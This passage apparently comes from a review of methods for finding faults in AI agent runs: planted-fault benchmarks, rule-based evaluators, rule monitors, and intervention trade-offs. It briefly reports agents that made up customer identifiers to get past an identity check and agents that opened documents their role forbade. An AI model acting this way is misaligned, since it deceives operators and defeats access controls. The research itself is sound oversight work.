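Planting faults saves researchers the work of labelling, but it can leave clues. Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers built the dataset by putting errors into successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed.

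Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that a simple word-based classifier identified the planted step in all 311 runs by one agent. The classifier scored each step separately, so it couldn't have checked whether the step contradicted anything else in the run. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, was right in 58.8% of runs.

On another benchmark, AFTraj, a classifier of this kind found more of the planted errors than GPT-4.1 did (65.7% against 48.1%) but fewer of the natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). Their overall scores were identical because the benchmark contained about twice as many planted errors as natural ones. The kinds of task also differed between the planted and natural errors, which may explain part of the gap.

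A more basic problem is that all these methods start with runs known to have failed. AgentRx's judge, for example, looks for the step that caused the failure. When a run seems to have succeeded, a reviewer first needs to know whether it contains a fault, and a program that always marks some step as faulty would not help with that.

Testing a diagnostic method only on failed runs can leave out many faults. In *VERSE* (2026), which describes a system for improving agent harnesses, researchers planted 3,868 single faults in runs that had solved their tasks. Only 1,382 (36%) made the run fail, and the researchers tested their diagnostic program only on those. The other 2,486 faults were quiet, since the runs still succeeded. Accuracy on known failures doesn't show how many quiet faults a method would find, or how often it would blame a sound run.

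### GroundEval's fixed checks

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) uses fixed rules to check which documents an agent searched for, opened and cited, instead of asking a model whether the run looks right. The program drafts a contract from an observed run, listing the places the agent must search and the documents it may use. A person corrects the draft, and the program then scores other runs against the corrected contract.

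The checks cover three kinds of question:

- **Absence:** did the agent look in all the required places before saying that something didn't exist?
- **Access:** could the person in the question have seen this evidence at the time?
- **Cause:** do the records link the two events, or did one simply follow the other?

In one test, an agent said a page had not been created. The page existed, but the agent had never opened it. Two language models rated the reply 0.9 and 0.85 out of 1, while GroundEval, which uses fixed rules, gave the answer 0 and the search 0.273. The models saw only the question and the reply, so the comparison doesn't show that fixed rules are better than a judge that reads the trajectory.

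GroundEval combines the scores for the answer and the search, then reduces the total if the agent opened forbidden evidence:

$$S = (w_a S_a + w_t S_t)(1 - v)^2$$

$S_a$ and $S_t$ are the answer and search scores, $w_a$ and $w_t$ are their weights, and $v$ is the violation rate. For questions about absence, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so the missing-page run scored 0.7 × 0.273, or 0.191. On an access question, the agent committed seven violations by opening documents that the person's role didn't allow them to see. The run's published score of 0.230 is exactly what the formula gives with no violations, so the penalty seems to be missing.

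The rules always give the same score to the same run, so it's easy to compare versions of an agent. But they can check only what is in the trace and the contract. GroundEval can confirm that an agent opened the refund table before answering, but not that the table was correct. If the observed run never used the table of late corrections and the reviewer didn't add it, the contract won't require the agent to use it. All three of Flynt's worked examples ended in wrong answers, so they don't demonstrate the case where GroundEval seems most useful, a right answer based on evidence the agent shouldn't have used.

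### Matching the check to the failure

Each kind of quiet failure needs a different preventive check, and each check depends on information that somebody has to supply.

| Failure | Check | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | Source labels | An up-to-date record of which source is authoritative | The label is wrong or missing |
| Stale context | Version check before the agent answers or acts | A version number or timestamp for everything the agent read | It blocks the agent over a harmless change |
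| Silent tool error | Second source | A source that doesn't share the same fault | Both copied the same wrong value |
| Missed edge case | Stronger tests | The unusual input and the correct result | The test rejects a valid alternative |
| Broken constraint | Required-step rule | A precise rule and access to the current state | The rule needs human judgment |

In an example from *TRACE* (2026), an agent's instruction file says that invoices under $50,000 can take the standard payment route, but the official policy sets the limit at $25,000. The agent follows the file and sends a $45,000 invoice down the wrong route. A source label marking the policy as authoritative would settle the conflict, as long as someone kept the label current.

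A version check shows whether a source has changed, but not whether the change matters. It can therefore block a harmless action, for instance after someone corrects a spelling mistake in the refund table without affecting the total. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) measures how often this happens. Concord, the program that repairs stale context, reduces the problem by checking whether an edit overlaps with what the agent read.

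A second source helps only if it is independent, as the payment ledger is in the refund example. Stronger tests can cause false alarms if they require details specific to one fix, as some of the new SWE-bench tests did at first.

Denying the refund agent access to customer records may be the best way to keep it out of them, but it is hard to work out in advance which permissions an agent needs. In a test by Zhao and colleagues on 1,187 agent configurations, a language model looking for unnecessary permissions had an F1 score of 0.695, compared with 0.601 for flagging every permission.

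### What rule checks cost

Rules that require certain steps can improve an agent's results as well as its compliance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used short programs to check a tool call's arguments and the database before the call ran. Blocking a forbidden change sometimes raised task success, because the agent couldn't have recovered from the state the change would have left the database in.

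Studies differ on how much checking slows an agent. In *VIGIL* (2026), checking a run took 4.38 seconds on average. Nearly all of that time was spent on one model call to translate the rules, and a firm could store and reuse the translation. The check itself took 0.27 seconds. In *Soteria* (2026), a rule monitor cut the median step in airline tasks from 2.5 seconds to about 1 second, because it stopped invalid calls before the agent had to recover from them.

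*The Verifier Tax* (Sah and Sah, 2026) found the opposite with two small models on τ-bench. Enforcement made conversations longer and used more computing power, without guaranteeing that the agent finished safely. The models often made up customer identifiers to get past the identity check. A block seems to save time only if the agent can find a permitted way to continue.

Broad rules can cause many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites a test in which general-purpose monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on an agent but also 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, blocking every flagged run would stop nearly a third of an agent's legitimate work.

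### When stepping in makes things worse

An accurate warning doesn't always help the agent. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict during a run whether the agent would fail (AUC 0.94). When the model predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

On HotpotQA, a multi-document question set, intervening during runs reduced the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64.0% to at most 38.5%. The other two models did not improve. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded. In a typical case, the agent abandoned a correct answer and started an unnecessary search.

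The overall effect depends on how many failing runs the intervention rescues and how many sound ones it spoils:

$$\text{change in success} = p\,r - (1 - p)\,d$$

Intervention helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$, where $p$ is the share of runs that would fail without it, $r$ is the share of those runs that it rescues, and $d$ is the share of the other runs that it spoils.

In a pilot with simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. Intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes. At those rates, intervention helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, and the predicted gain was about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test, the best gain was 2.8 points. For intervention to help an agent that fails in only 5% of runs, the share of failures it rescues would have to be more than 19 times the share of successes it spoils. Even if it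 rescued every failure, it would do more harm than good if it spoiled more than about 5% of the successes.

Better prediction wouldn't have solved the problem. On HotpotQA, intervening only in runs that were certain to fail would have raised success by 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running the agent twice and choosing the better result would have raised it by 6.7 to 11.0 points. The second range is an upper limit, because choosing the better result requires knowing which run was right. Repeating a run is also safer when the agent is answering a question than when it is making a payment. For a payment, the firm would have to try both runs on a copy of the system before letting either one move money.
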